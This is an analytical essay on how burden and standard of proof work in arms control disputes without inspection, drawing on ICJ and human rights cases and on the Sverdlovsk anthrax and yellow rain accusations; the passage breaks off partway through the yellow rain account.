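# Burden-of-proof presumptions in treaties without independent verification

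## What a burden of proof means when no inspector can check

Some arms control treaties forbid an activity without giving anyone the right to inspect for it. State A can then accuse state B of running a banned weapons programme, and B can deny it, with no inspection to settle the matter. Other governments must still decide how to treat B. When the evidence is inconclusive, their decision depends on who had to prove what, to what standard, and what follows if one side keeps silent. Courts have long had rules on these points, and their vocabulary is also useful for treaty disputes, although courts rarely hear such disputes.

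Suppose the treaty bans biological weapons. A publishes satellite images of an undeclared building with guards and heavy air filters, and a former employee's statement that staff there grow anthrax for weapons. B publishes a building permit for a vaccine plant but refuses to release the plant's production records. A third government reads both files and finds the two accounts equally likely. Its conclusion should then depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

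### The legal terms, applied to the same two files

The *burden of proof* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, a third government judging A's accusation against B treats B as compliant if A bears the burden and as a violator if B does. International courts start from the rule that the party alleging a fact must prove it. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, repeated this rule but refused to treat it as absolute, because who should bear the burden depends on the type of fact in dispute.

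A *standard of proof* sets how sure the decision-maker must be. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (Farnelli 2022) lists three that scholars have found in the court's case law. Under the *prima facie* standard, a party's evidence establishes a fact if the other side does not rebut it. A preponderance of evidence means that one side's evidence outweighs the other's, making the fact more likely than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires near-certainty. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it falls short of a preponderance, and A's claim against B fails. A reader who leaned slightly towards A's account would find against B under the preponderance standard but clear B under proof beyond reasonable doubt.

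A New York family court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a pocketbook, but conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, so the judge sent the boy to a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970), solely because of the standard of proof.

No text settles which standard of proof applies between states. The Statute and Rules of the International Court of Justice contain no provision on it, and Farnelli argues that national laws differ too much to supply a general principle. Judges therefore choose the standard, and in his reading they adjust it to the gravity of the charge and to whether the other side submits opposing evidence.

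The *burden of production* is lighter than the burden of proof. It requires a party to offer some evidence or an explanation, but not to settle the whole question. B's building permit would probably meet it, but a bare denial would not. This duty matters most when combined with a *rebuttable presumption*, a rule that once the accuser shows a basic fact, the decision-maker takes a further fact as true until the accused disproves it. *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (North Dakota Courts, 2014) gives the example of a letter, where proof that someone posted it stands in for proof that it arrived. It explains that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and that lawmakers may adopt one because the presumed fact is probable, because it speeds up a trial, because one side has better access to the evidence, or for policy reasons. Unequal access is the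 reason that fits arms control best. A treaty could provide that an undeclared building with guards and heavy air filters counts as a weapons plant until its owner shows otherwise.

American law has two rules for how much the accused owner must show, and they give opposite results on the files that A and B have produced. Under the version that legal scholars associate with Thayer, which the federal courts follow in *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the accused has only to produce some evidence. B's permit is enough, so the presumption disappears, the evidence is again evenly balanced, and A loses. Under Morgan's version, which North Dakota follows, the accused takes on the whole burden of proof and must show that the innocent account is the more probable one. B has not done so and therefore loses. B would have won under both versions if it had shown that the innocent account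 was more probable, and lost under both if it had produced nothing. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, which follows Thayer on this point, provides that if the accused produces nothing, the presumed fact "must be deemed proved". A treaty clause that merely creates "a presumption" therefore doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as this one.

Drafters can also turn a presumption into a ban without meaning to, if they leave B no practical way to rebut it. The North Dakota Courts regard a so-called conclusive presumption as substantive law rather than a rule about proof. By the same reasoning, a treaty that always counts such a building as a violation bans the building.

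An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws against a party for withholding evidence it controls. Because B will not release the production records it holds, the third government may infer that they would hurt B's case. The burden of proof stays on A, but B's refusal counts in A's favor. If the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced, the refusal is enough to meet a preponderance standard, though hardly enough for near-certainty.

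The judges in *Diallo* reasoned in this way without using the term. Guinea had sued Congo over the detention and expulsion of Mr Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Congo claimed that it had released him two days after his arrest in November 1995 and rearrested him only the following January. It could not produce administrative documents for either event, and the International Court of Justice concluded that he had spent the whole 66 days in detention. Whether missing papers count against a state depends, the court said, on whether the duty in question normally leaves a written record and on how many years have passed. Congo's poor record-keeping also did not prove everything that Guinea alleged. The court rejected Guinea's claim that guards had threatened Mr Diallo with death because Guinea offered no evidence of it.

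The inference is weaker still for weapons programmes, because a government can have innocent reasons for secrecy. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), an expert study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that some people in business and defence feared that inspectors of biotechnology plants and biodefence laboratories would come upon trade secrets and national security information unrelated to compliance. B's refusal is some evidence against B, but its strength depends on how often compliant states would also refuse.

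### Why a denial is hard to prove

A has less to prove than B. A can prove its case by showing anthrax bombs in a single hall, but if B opens eleven halls, A can still answer that the programme is in a twelfth. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the retired American arms control official Edward Ifft (2005) applies similar reasoning even to treaties that have inspectors. He argues that an international organisation may know enough to declare a state in breach, but should be careful about certifying that a state complies, because its inspectors may have missed the relevant site, come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. He adds that this principle, taken to extremes, guarantees that no dispute ever ends.

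The difficulty depends heavily on what the treaty bans. Biological weapons are close to the worst case. The quantities are so small, the GCSP experts write, that someone could do the prohibited work in a closet, and even a look inside may not be enough, because work on anthrax is legal if it is for a vaccine but not if it is for a weapon. At the other extreme, Krass (1985), in *Verification*, examined a scenario popular among American critics of arms control, in which the Soviet Union secretly assembled 500 long-range missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long, in scattered sheds. He thought it absurd, and proposed as a working hypothesis that the greater the military significance of a violation, the less likely it is to stay secret. This hypothesis fits missiles much better than biological weapons. Where it holds, a long search that finds nothing is real evidence of compliance.

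Some accusers ignore the distinction. Krass quotes an American official who opposed a ban on anti-satellite weapons by saying "for all we know there are antisatellite weapons up there now". At the time, the United States was tracking every Soviet launch and the debris of satellites more than twenty years old. The same argument could be made against any state and any treaty.

The solution in *Diallo* is less helpful for arms control than it looks. Guinea complained that Congo had not given Mr Diallo certain procedural guarantees. The International Court of Justice held that an applicant cannot, as a general rule, be expected to prove such a negative, because a public authority that followed the procedure can usually produce the papers. So the court moved the burden towards Congo, which would have had to prove that something had happened and could be expected to have records of it. If B is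 accused of running a secret weapons programme, it also has the papers, but it would have to prove that something does not exist. Reversing the burden of proof in an arms treaty would therefore require more of the accused than the court required of Congo.

An innocent B also has reason to want inspectors, because without them it can offer only its word and whatever documents it chooses to publish. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists letting compliant states demonstrate their compliance openly and continuously as one of the purposes of verification.

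### Who watches and who decides

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means gathering signs, for instance by photographing B's building from a satellite. Verification, in Ifft's usage, means judging, at the political level, whether those signs show a breach, although many people use the word for monitoring too. Enforcement is how other states respond to a breach, from a mild rebuke to sanctions or military action. The burden and standard of proof apply to verification, and they are needed even when monitoring is good. For example, on 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa. Nobody reported accompanying seismic or radioactive traces. In 2007 the GCSP experts noted that considerable scientific work had still not produced an agreed conclusion on whether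 the flash was a nuclear test.

Treaties fall into three groups according to who may check:

- Some, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, provide for no verification, although a party to that convention may complain to the UN Security Council.
- Others, such as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, rely only on *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence.
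- Others again, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, send inspectors and may allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.

Even when states have a right to inspect, they may not use it. According to the GCSP experts, states had voiced suspicions under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2007, but none had tried to resolve them through a challenge inspection.

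States also have very unequal national technical means. Ifft puts the United States far ahead of every other country, and asks how a state such as Bolivia is supposed to judge technical activities in Iran. Intelligence services guard their sources and methods, so the accuser, like the accused, may have evidence it will not show.

The GCSP experts found no arms control treaty under which one party can take another before an independent court and the accused must answer and accept the judgment. In treaties between two states, each judges the other's compliance, usually after confidential talks in a joint commission. The US State Department also reports its findings on other countries' compliance to Congress. In larger treaties, a council or conference of the parties may decide, and its members are governments with alliances and trade interests. The Security Council sits above these bodies and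 can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto action.

In court, the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the court has to rule, but a political body can leave the charge undecided. The GCSP experts raised as open questions whether such a body may declare a state innocent and how an undecided charge comes off the agenda. A veto can protect an accused state whatever the evidence, but it is not a finding that the state complied. The accusing government remains free to act on its own conclusion, using its own standard of proof.

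### Two kinds of error

Anyone who judges compliance without inspections will sometimes be wrong, either by treating a compliant state as a violator (a *false accusation*) or by treating a violator as compliant (a *missed violation*). Justice Harlan explained in a separate opinion in *Winship* that courts can form only a belief about what probably happened, and that the standard of proof affects which mistakes they make more often. If criminal courts convicted on a preponderance of the evidence, they would free fewer guilty people but run a far greater risk of convicting innocent ones. In a private suit over money, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so a preponderance is enough. In *Addington v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the standard as a way to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants".

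When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the outcome here too. Placing it on the accuser, A, lets more violations go unrecognized, while placing it on the accused, B, condemns more compliant states. Inspectors can reduce both errors because they bring new evidence. A burden rule mostly reduces one error by increasing the other, and one can calculate the tradeoff given an estimate of how common violations are. A rule that induces B to open its records is an exception because it also improves the evidence.

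Criminal law rests on a settled view that convicting the innocent is far worse than freeing the guilty. Treaty parties have no such agreement. UNIDIR points out that a serious breach of most arms treaties threatens other states' security, and that those states need to detect it early enough to respond. That favours acting on weak evidence. But the GCSP experts describe the risk that a government builds suspicion from facts that are equally true of many other states. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to make biological weapons. A presumption of breach based on that capability would fall mostly on compliant states.

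Where no written rule assigns the burden of proof, the politics of the day tend to decide who bears it. Krass describes how the middle levels of American intelligence filtered reports on Soviet compliance before they reached decision-makers. In the 1970s they screened out ambiguous signs, which supported the belief that the Soviet Union was essentially complying. Under President Reagan, officials read such signs as a pattern of systematic cheating. Krass was a critic of Reagan's accusations, and his account reflects his sympathies, but the later record supports neither approach. Ifft recalls that overzealous accusers had mistaken earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites. The Soviet Union had also breached the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its explanations were plausible enough to persuade some people in the West,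 but it eventually admitted breaching both.

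## Corfu Channel 1949: how courts treat evidence that only the accused holds

The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the first dispute it decided, the *Corfu Channel case* (1949). Britain blamed Albania for mines that had killed British sailors in Albanian waters. Albania controlled the coast, the look-out posts and most of the witnesses. Britain was in much the same position as a government that accuses another of a secret weapons programme. It could show that something suspicious had happened, but it had no right to go ashore and find out who was behind it. The Court refused to move the burden of proof to Albania, but Britain still won on a narrower charge than its original one.

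### What Albania must have known

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her back. By the British count 44 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the channel. By the end of the hearings Albania no longer disputed that someone had laid them recently.

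Britain offered three accounts of Albania's guilt. It hardly pursued the most serious, that Albania had laid the mines itself, because Albania had no navy and only a few launches and motor boats. It put more effort into the claim that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers in the port of Sibenik, and that the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two experts to Sibenik to check. It did not decide whether Kovacic was telling the truth, but found that his story did not prove that these ships had mined Albanian waters. It treated what he had heard from other people as mere allegation. It also found that a treaty of alliance between Albania and Yugoslavia did not show that they had committed a crime together.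 The judges said that such a grave charge called for "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

The remaining claim was that Albania must have known of the minelaying, whoever did it. The International Court of Justice answered with a rule that lawyers still quote. A state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it must also say what it has done to find out. This duty comes close to a burden of production. Because the victim often cannot obtain direct proof from territory that another state controls, it should also be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

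The Court relaxed the rules on the kind of evidence Britain could use, but did not lower the standard of proof. Britain could use inferences to prove Albania's knowledge only if they left no room for reasonable doubt.

Albania's behaviour helped persuade the majority. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait since May 1946 at the latest. That month a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers, and the government demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An Albanian captain who stood in for the commander of the coastal defences in the two weeks before the explosions testified that look-outs had to report every movement to him. The mines were new, so someone had laid them during this watch. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters. It did not warn shipping or open an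 investigation, although Greece had immediately appointed a commission of inquiry. The majority found this hard to reconcile with ignorance, but consistent with a government that knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

Other facts concerned what the look-outs could have seen. The minelayers had set two rows of mines, the nearest only 500 metres from the shore, and the experts estimated that this took two to two and a half hours. In January 1949 the Court had its experts test on the spot whether anyone could have done this unobserved. On a moonless night they watched from the look-out post at St. George's Monastery for a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long and very low on the water. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away. The experts considered it indisputable that coastguards keeping a normal look-out with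 binoculars in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying.

The Court held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible for the explosions. It remained unknown who had laid the mines, but Albania had violated its duty to warn the British ships. A look-out had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities did nothing.

Judge Zoričić, one of the dissenters, thought the majority had only suspicions and conjectures. Nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like. The one post that would necessarily have observed the minelaying, at Denta Point, may not have existed. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, so its look-outs might have seen ships pass without seeing what they were doing. He put Albania's odd behaviour down to a new government with no experience of diplomacy. The night test supports him in part,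 because the motor ship disappeared from view at slightly less than 2,000 metres. Still, Albania watched its coast closely, unknown ships were near the shore for two hours, and the government showed no curiosity afterwards. These facts make it likely that Albania knew about the minelaying, but it is less clear that they meet the majority's own test of leaving no room for reasonable doubt.

### The orders that Britain kept secret

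Albania in turn accused the British squadron of coming to intimidate the country and spy on its defences. It argued that the squadron had therefore forfeited the right of innocent passage, which allows warships to pass peacefully through international straits. The commander of the *Volage* had reported that his ship made the most of the opportunity to study Albania's defences, and he had mentioned documents labelled XCU. The Court asked Britain to produce them. Britain's representative refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the British witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

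The judges did not draw an adverse inference from the refusal, although this looks like a textbook case for one. They said they could draw no conclusions from it other than those "to which the actual events gave rise". Those events favoured Britain. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, had not fired even after two of them hit mines, and had observed the coast after the explosions, when they had reason to fear an attack. The Court found by fourteen votes to two that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

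The orders would have been the best evidence of why the squadron was there, since the ships' conduct was only indirect evidence. The Court treated Albania's failure to protest about the mines as evidence that it knew about them, but drew no adverse inference from Britain's refusal to give the judges the orders they had requested. This difference is defensible because every navy keeps its orders secret, whether or not they are lawful, but few governments would ignore a foreign minefield 500 metres from their own coast.

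In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce evidence, and the Court inferred nothing from the refusal. It drew inferences against Albania, because Albania controlled the territory and because of how it had behaved. Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (Tomka and Proulx, 2015) describes the Court as drawing flexible inferences against the state that had refused to produce evidence, and this reading carries some authority because Tomka was a judge of the Court and its former president. But the case is weak support for the idea that a court will draw inferences against a state because it withholds documents. The Court's Statute also gives judges little power to penalize a refusal. They may call for any document, and if a party refuses, they take "formal note" of it.

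In November 1946, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters against Albania's express wishes, supported by an aircraft carrier and cruisers. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before the culprits could remove them. The Court rejected this argument because a right to seize evidence on foreign territory would in practice belong to the most powerful states, and it declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. It still used what the sweep had found. Tomka and Proulx explain that Albania had not objected to the evidence. An accuser may therefore break the law by carrying out its own inspection by force and still win its case with the results.

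### The rule in later judgments

*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) concerned American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States did not attend the hearings on the merits, but Nicaragua could not win by default, because the Statute requires the judges to satisfy themselves that a claim against an absent state is well founded in fact and law. The party that alleged a fact still had to prove it. The Court also repeated what it had said about territorial control in 1949, this time in Nicaragua's favour. The United States had accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. The judges said that even if weapons had crossed Nicaraguan territory on their way there, the government's responsibility still had to be proved.

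The judgment is also the source of several rules about weak evidence, which Tomka and Proulx summarise. Hearsay carries little weight. Press reports can corroborate a fact but cannot prove it, and many reports of the same event may come from a single source. An official's admission against the interest of his own government counts for much more. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the Court added that it treats material prepared specially for the proceedings with caution. By these rules, the dossiers that governments publish when they accuse each other of breaking an arms treaty would often carry little weight.

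In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court held that "the applicant must establish its case", as quoted in Just Security's *Proving Genocide*. The evidence had to be "fully conclusive", and the judges would infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if there was no other reasonable explanation for that conduct.

Serbia held some of the evidence in Belgrade, including minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the army. It had released the minutes with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to demand complete copies and argued that a refusal should reverse the burden of proof. The Court did not demand the copies or reverse the burden. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the UN's criminal tribunal for Yugoslavia, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court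 might draw its own conclusions. Tomka and Proulx count this as a case in which the Court declined to draw an adverse inference. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought that Serbia's refusal should have shifted the burden or at least allowed the freer inferences of 1949. His objection is hard to answer, because even extensive evidence from other sources is a poor substitute for minutes of the meetings at which the accused leaders decided what to do. The Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that their acts were not attributable to Serbia. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and for not cooperating with the tribunal.

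In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina made a different argument for reversing the burden, in a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on their shared border river. It relied on the precautionary approach in environmental law, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious harm. Some lawyers conclude from this that whoever wants to carry out a risky activity must prove it safe. Argentina claimed that the treaty governing the river required Uruguay to show that the mill would do no significant damage. Failing that, it argued, the treaty divided the burden, so that Uruguay had to prove the mill harmless and Argentina had to prove it harmful.

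As Tomka and Proulx report, the Court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but it did not accept that the approach reversed the burden of proof or placed it equally on the two sides. Uruguay still had to cooperate by providing evidence in its possession. Argentina then lost its pollution claim. It could not show, for example, that the mill had caused an alleged rise in phenolic substances in the water.

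This holding is narrow because the judges were interpreting one treaty, and the parties to another could write a reversal of the burden of proof into its text. The environmental argument also fits arms control less well than the language of risk suggests. Everyone could see the mill, and Argentina could take samples from the river, so the dispute was about what a known activity would do. When a state denies having a weapons programme, the dispute is about whether the activity exists, and a state without a programme has nothing it could prove harmless.

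Argentina did win on one point. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the river commission and Argentina about the project in time, as it was obliged to. Britain and Bosnia had also failed to prove their gravest charges, but Britain won on a duty to warn and Bosnia on a duty to prevent. These lesser duties are easier to enforce because the accuser need not prove what happened in secret, only that the other state knew, or should have known, and did not act. Treaty drafters who cannot get inspections could therefore add duties whose breach outsiders can observe, such as a duty to announce certain facilities before building them.

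*Diallo*, decided seven months after *Pulp Mills*, is the closest the Court has come to shifting the burden of proof. Before 2010, when only one party had access to the evidence, the Court had mostly responded by accepting inferences more readily. In *Diallo* it also excused the applicant from proving a negative.

### Myanmar and the limits of inference

On 19 November 2026 the Court applied the 1949 rule to a charge of genocide. The Gambia had sued Myanmar over its army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya minority, in which soldiers killed thousands of people and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar had kept UN investigators out, and argued that it had been fighting insurgents. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the Court's first such finding against a state.

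The majority kept the standard of proof from the *Bosnian Genocide* case. According to *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, where Myanmar had controlled the information, denied investigators access or failed to investigate properly, the majority used the "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" that *Corfu Channel* had allowed in 1949. It combined UN reports, witness statements and satellite images, and considered hate speech, earlier military operations and attacks on children as well as the killings. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that the burden of proof stayed on The Gambia throughout, although Myanmar's lack of cooperation made inferences easier to draw.

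The six dissenters doubted that the standard had stayed the same. According to Akin, they thought the majority had diluted the threshold by accumulating contextual material, and had not ruled out other reasonable explanations, such as expulsion and collective punishment. Mark Kersten, a Canadian scholar of criminal justice, sides with the majority in *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), where he writes, "The standard did not change."

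Both sides have a point. Nothing changed formally, but a standard of near-certainty is easier to meet if judges may fill gaps in the record with inferences against the party that caused them. Even under this freer approach, Myanmar's obstruction did not make up for a missing element of the charge. The Gambia also claimed that Myanmar had restricted movement, food and medical care to deliberately impose living conditions meant to destroy the Rohingya. The Court dismissed this claim because the evidence did not show that the conditions could, over time, have killed a substantial part of the group.

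The Court had also ordered Myanmar in 2020 to preserve evidence, and it now found that Myanmar had breached the order. Such an order gives the accused state a separate duty that others can enforce even if they never learn what the lost evidence contained. But it helps only once a court is involved, and here that was more than two years after the killings.

### Judges who want clearer standards

Some of the Court's judges have complained that its standard of proof is unpredictable. In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* (2003), Judge Higgins urged it to "make clear what standards of proof it requires to establish what sorts of facts". Farnelli lists similar doubts from Judge Schwebel in *Nicaragua* and Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma in *Pulp Mills*. Al-Khasawneh and Simma also criticised their colleagues for weighing the scientific evidence without appointing experts, even though the Court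 had used experts effectively in 1949. Several scholars go further and call the Court's practice inconsistent.

The Court is open to criticism for describing the standard of proof in different ways. In *Corfu Channel* alone, the judges wrote of decisive legal proof, conclusive evidence, a degree of certainty and the absence of reasonable doubt. Later judgments refer to evidence that is sufficient, convincing or fully conclusive. Tomka and Proulx say that the usual standard is close to a preponderance of the evidence, which is lower than the standard applied in the genocide cases.

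Farnelli defends the Court, arguing that most of these phrases are different names for the same few standards, and that the judges adjust them consistently to the charge and the opposing evidence. When one state does not appear, they use a simpler analysis designed to keep the parties on an equal footing. This account may well be accurate, but it is of limited help to a government deciding now which records to keep and which to disclose. A state accused of making biological weapons could argue that such a grave charge requires fully conclusive evidence. Its accuser could reply that a preponderance of the evidence is enough, because a treaty breach is not a crime like genocide. Neither could cite a judgment that settles the matter.

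Others object that the standard for grave charges is too high. Six months before the Myanmar judgment, Khan Khalid Adnan argued in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) that the Court's tests were structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare. The judgment showed that an applicant can meet them, but the evidence in that case included mass killing, burned villages and hundreds of thousands of refugees. A hidden laboratory leaves far fewer traces, so if judges asked for the same certainty about a secret weapons programme, a violator could usually avoid a finding by denying outsiders access.

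### When a prisoner dies or disappears

Human rights courts have been more willing to require the accused state to answer. Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, disappeared in 1981 after armed men seized him in Tegucigalpa. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the usual rule that the accuser, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, had to prove its case. But the commission could do so indirectly, by showing that the authorities carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances and that Velásquez's case fitted this practice. Honduras could not then rely on the absence of evidence that nobody could obtain without its cooperation. The court also said that it could treat silence or evasive answers as an admission, unless the rest of the record indicated otherwise. It found Honduras responsible.

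The European Court of Human Rights put the point more strongly in *Salman v. Turkey* (2000). Agit Salman, a taxi driver, died within a day of his arrest in Adana in 1992, with bruises and a broken breastbone. Turkey blamed heart disease and said attempts to revive him had broken the bone. The judges held that when events are largely or wholly within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, as they are in a police station, an injury or death in custody creates a strong presumption of fact. The authorities may then bear the burden of giving a satisfactory and convincing explanation. The judges found Turkey's explanation unconvincing and ruled against the state.

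Human rights courts emphasise the state's exclusive knowledge when they shift the burden of proof, and that reason applies just as well to a closed weapons plant. But it cannot be the whole justification, because the International Court of Justice did not shift the burden to Albania, which had exclusive control of its coast, or to Myanmar, which had exclusive control of Rakhine State.

Custody has other features that make shifting the burden of proof fair. The basic fact is easy to establish and already suspicious, because a man who was alive when the police took him is dead. Everyone agrees that the death took place, and the police have to explain it. They chose to take control of him and have a duty to keep him safe. If they are innocent, they can clear themselves with evidence such as custody registers, medical examinations, an autopsy and the officers' testimony. The accuser is usually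 a family with no investigators of its own.

Few accusations under arms treaties have these features. The accuser is another government, which may own satellites and run spies. Often the basic fact is a building or a purchase with many innocent uses, and the accused would have to prove that a programme does not exist anywhere on its territory. The UN Security Council imposed such a duty on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq had lost the war and inspectors knew it had weapons. An unexplained outbreak of disease near a military laboratory would be closer to a death in custody, because the government would have to explain an actual event and would have the patients, the tissue samples and the laboratory's records.

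*Diallo* supports this distinction. Although both parties were states, Congo had to answer only for how its officials had treated one man in their custody.

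## Sverdlovsk and yellow rain: two accusations against the Soviet Union

In 1980 American officials blamed a Soviet military laboratory for anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. As in the custody cases, nobody disputed the deaths. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks on villagers in Laos and Cambodia, but it was doubtful whether those attacks had happened. The Soviet Union denied both charges, and the United States had no right to inspect in either case. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years investigating both charges and helped to prove the first and discredit the second.

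### Anthrax downwind of Compound 19

An anthrax epidemic broke out in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. The Western press did not report it until early 1980. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, American officials alleged that a military plant was mass-producing the anthrax bacterium and that an accident there had caused the deaths.

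The charge depended on how the victims had caught anthrax. People can get it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that natural anthrax is almost always the skin form, so a large cluster of lung infections would point to a release into the air. But the Soviet government turned down requests to let independent scientists into the city.

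Later in 1980 Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals blamed tainted meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the fullest version of this account, which two Soviet physicians presented in the United States in 1988. The physicians said that anthrax had broken out among animals south of the city and that 96 people had fallen ill. Of these, 79 had the intestinal form, which comes from eating infected meat, and 64 of them died. The other 17 had the skin form and survived.

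Four of the scientists who later wrote the 1994 study heard the physicians speak and found their case plausible, but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies. Much of the account was true, but the claim that meat had infected the human victims was false. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before 1917, and livestock south of the city died of it in April 1979. During the epidemic, the authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and seized and burned such meat at highway checkpoints.

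From 1990, Russian newspapers printed interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official story. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". This was an admission against his country's interest, but Yeltsin was passing on what the KGB had told him and gave no details. The chairman of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt that the infection had come from the facility.

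Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the list of victims from sources that it could check against one another. It had a government list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. It also had the names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and friends, who knew where the victims had spent their days. The team left out three people on the government list because a new examination of their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. Its final table listed 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived.

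The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. It mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April, and 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Five men neither lived nor worked in that part of the city, but they had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. One man's diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day.

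Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further out along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team then checked wind readings from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and 4 April, when the first known patient fell ill, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the facility during the day on 2 April. They estimated that anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram could have escaped.

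Tainted meat cannot explain why the victims lay along the path of one day's wind. But the study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing. Officials at the facility said that they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Miller reports in *Anthrax Mystery* that a team under the geneticist Paul Keim later sequenced the bacterium from the tissue of two victims. Keim called it "an ordinary strain", similar to some that the Soviets and the Chinese had used for vaccines. The proof of a weapons programme came from several senior defectors, who independently described a Soviet programme of massive scale, according to Tucker (2001) in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*.

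### What the refugees described

The second accusation began with reports from Hmong refugees. The Hmong, a highland people in Laos, had fought for the CIA against the communists who took power there in 1975. Tens of thousands fled to Thailand, and many said that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and that people then vomited, bled and died. Fighters resisting the Vietnamese army in Cambodia told similar stories. According to Tucker, by December 1981 the reports covered 260 attacks with at least 6,500 deaths in Laos and 124 attacks with 981 deaths in Cambodia.

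On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence. Laboratory tests had found high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, and Haig said that these did not occur naturally in the region. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Laos and Vietnam and of using them itself in Afghanistan. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), a government scientist had objected two weeks earlier that publishing would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests, but Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, overruled her.

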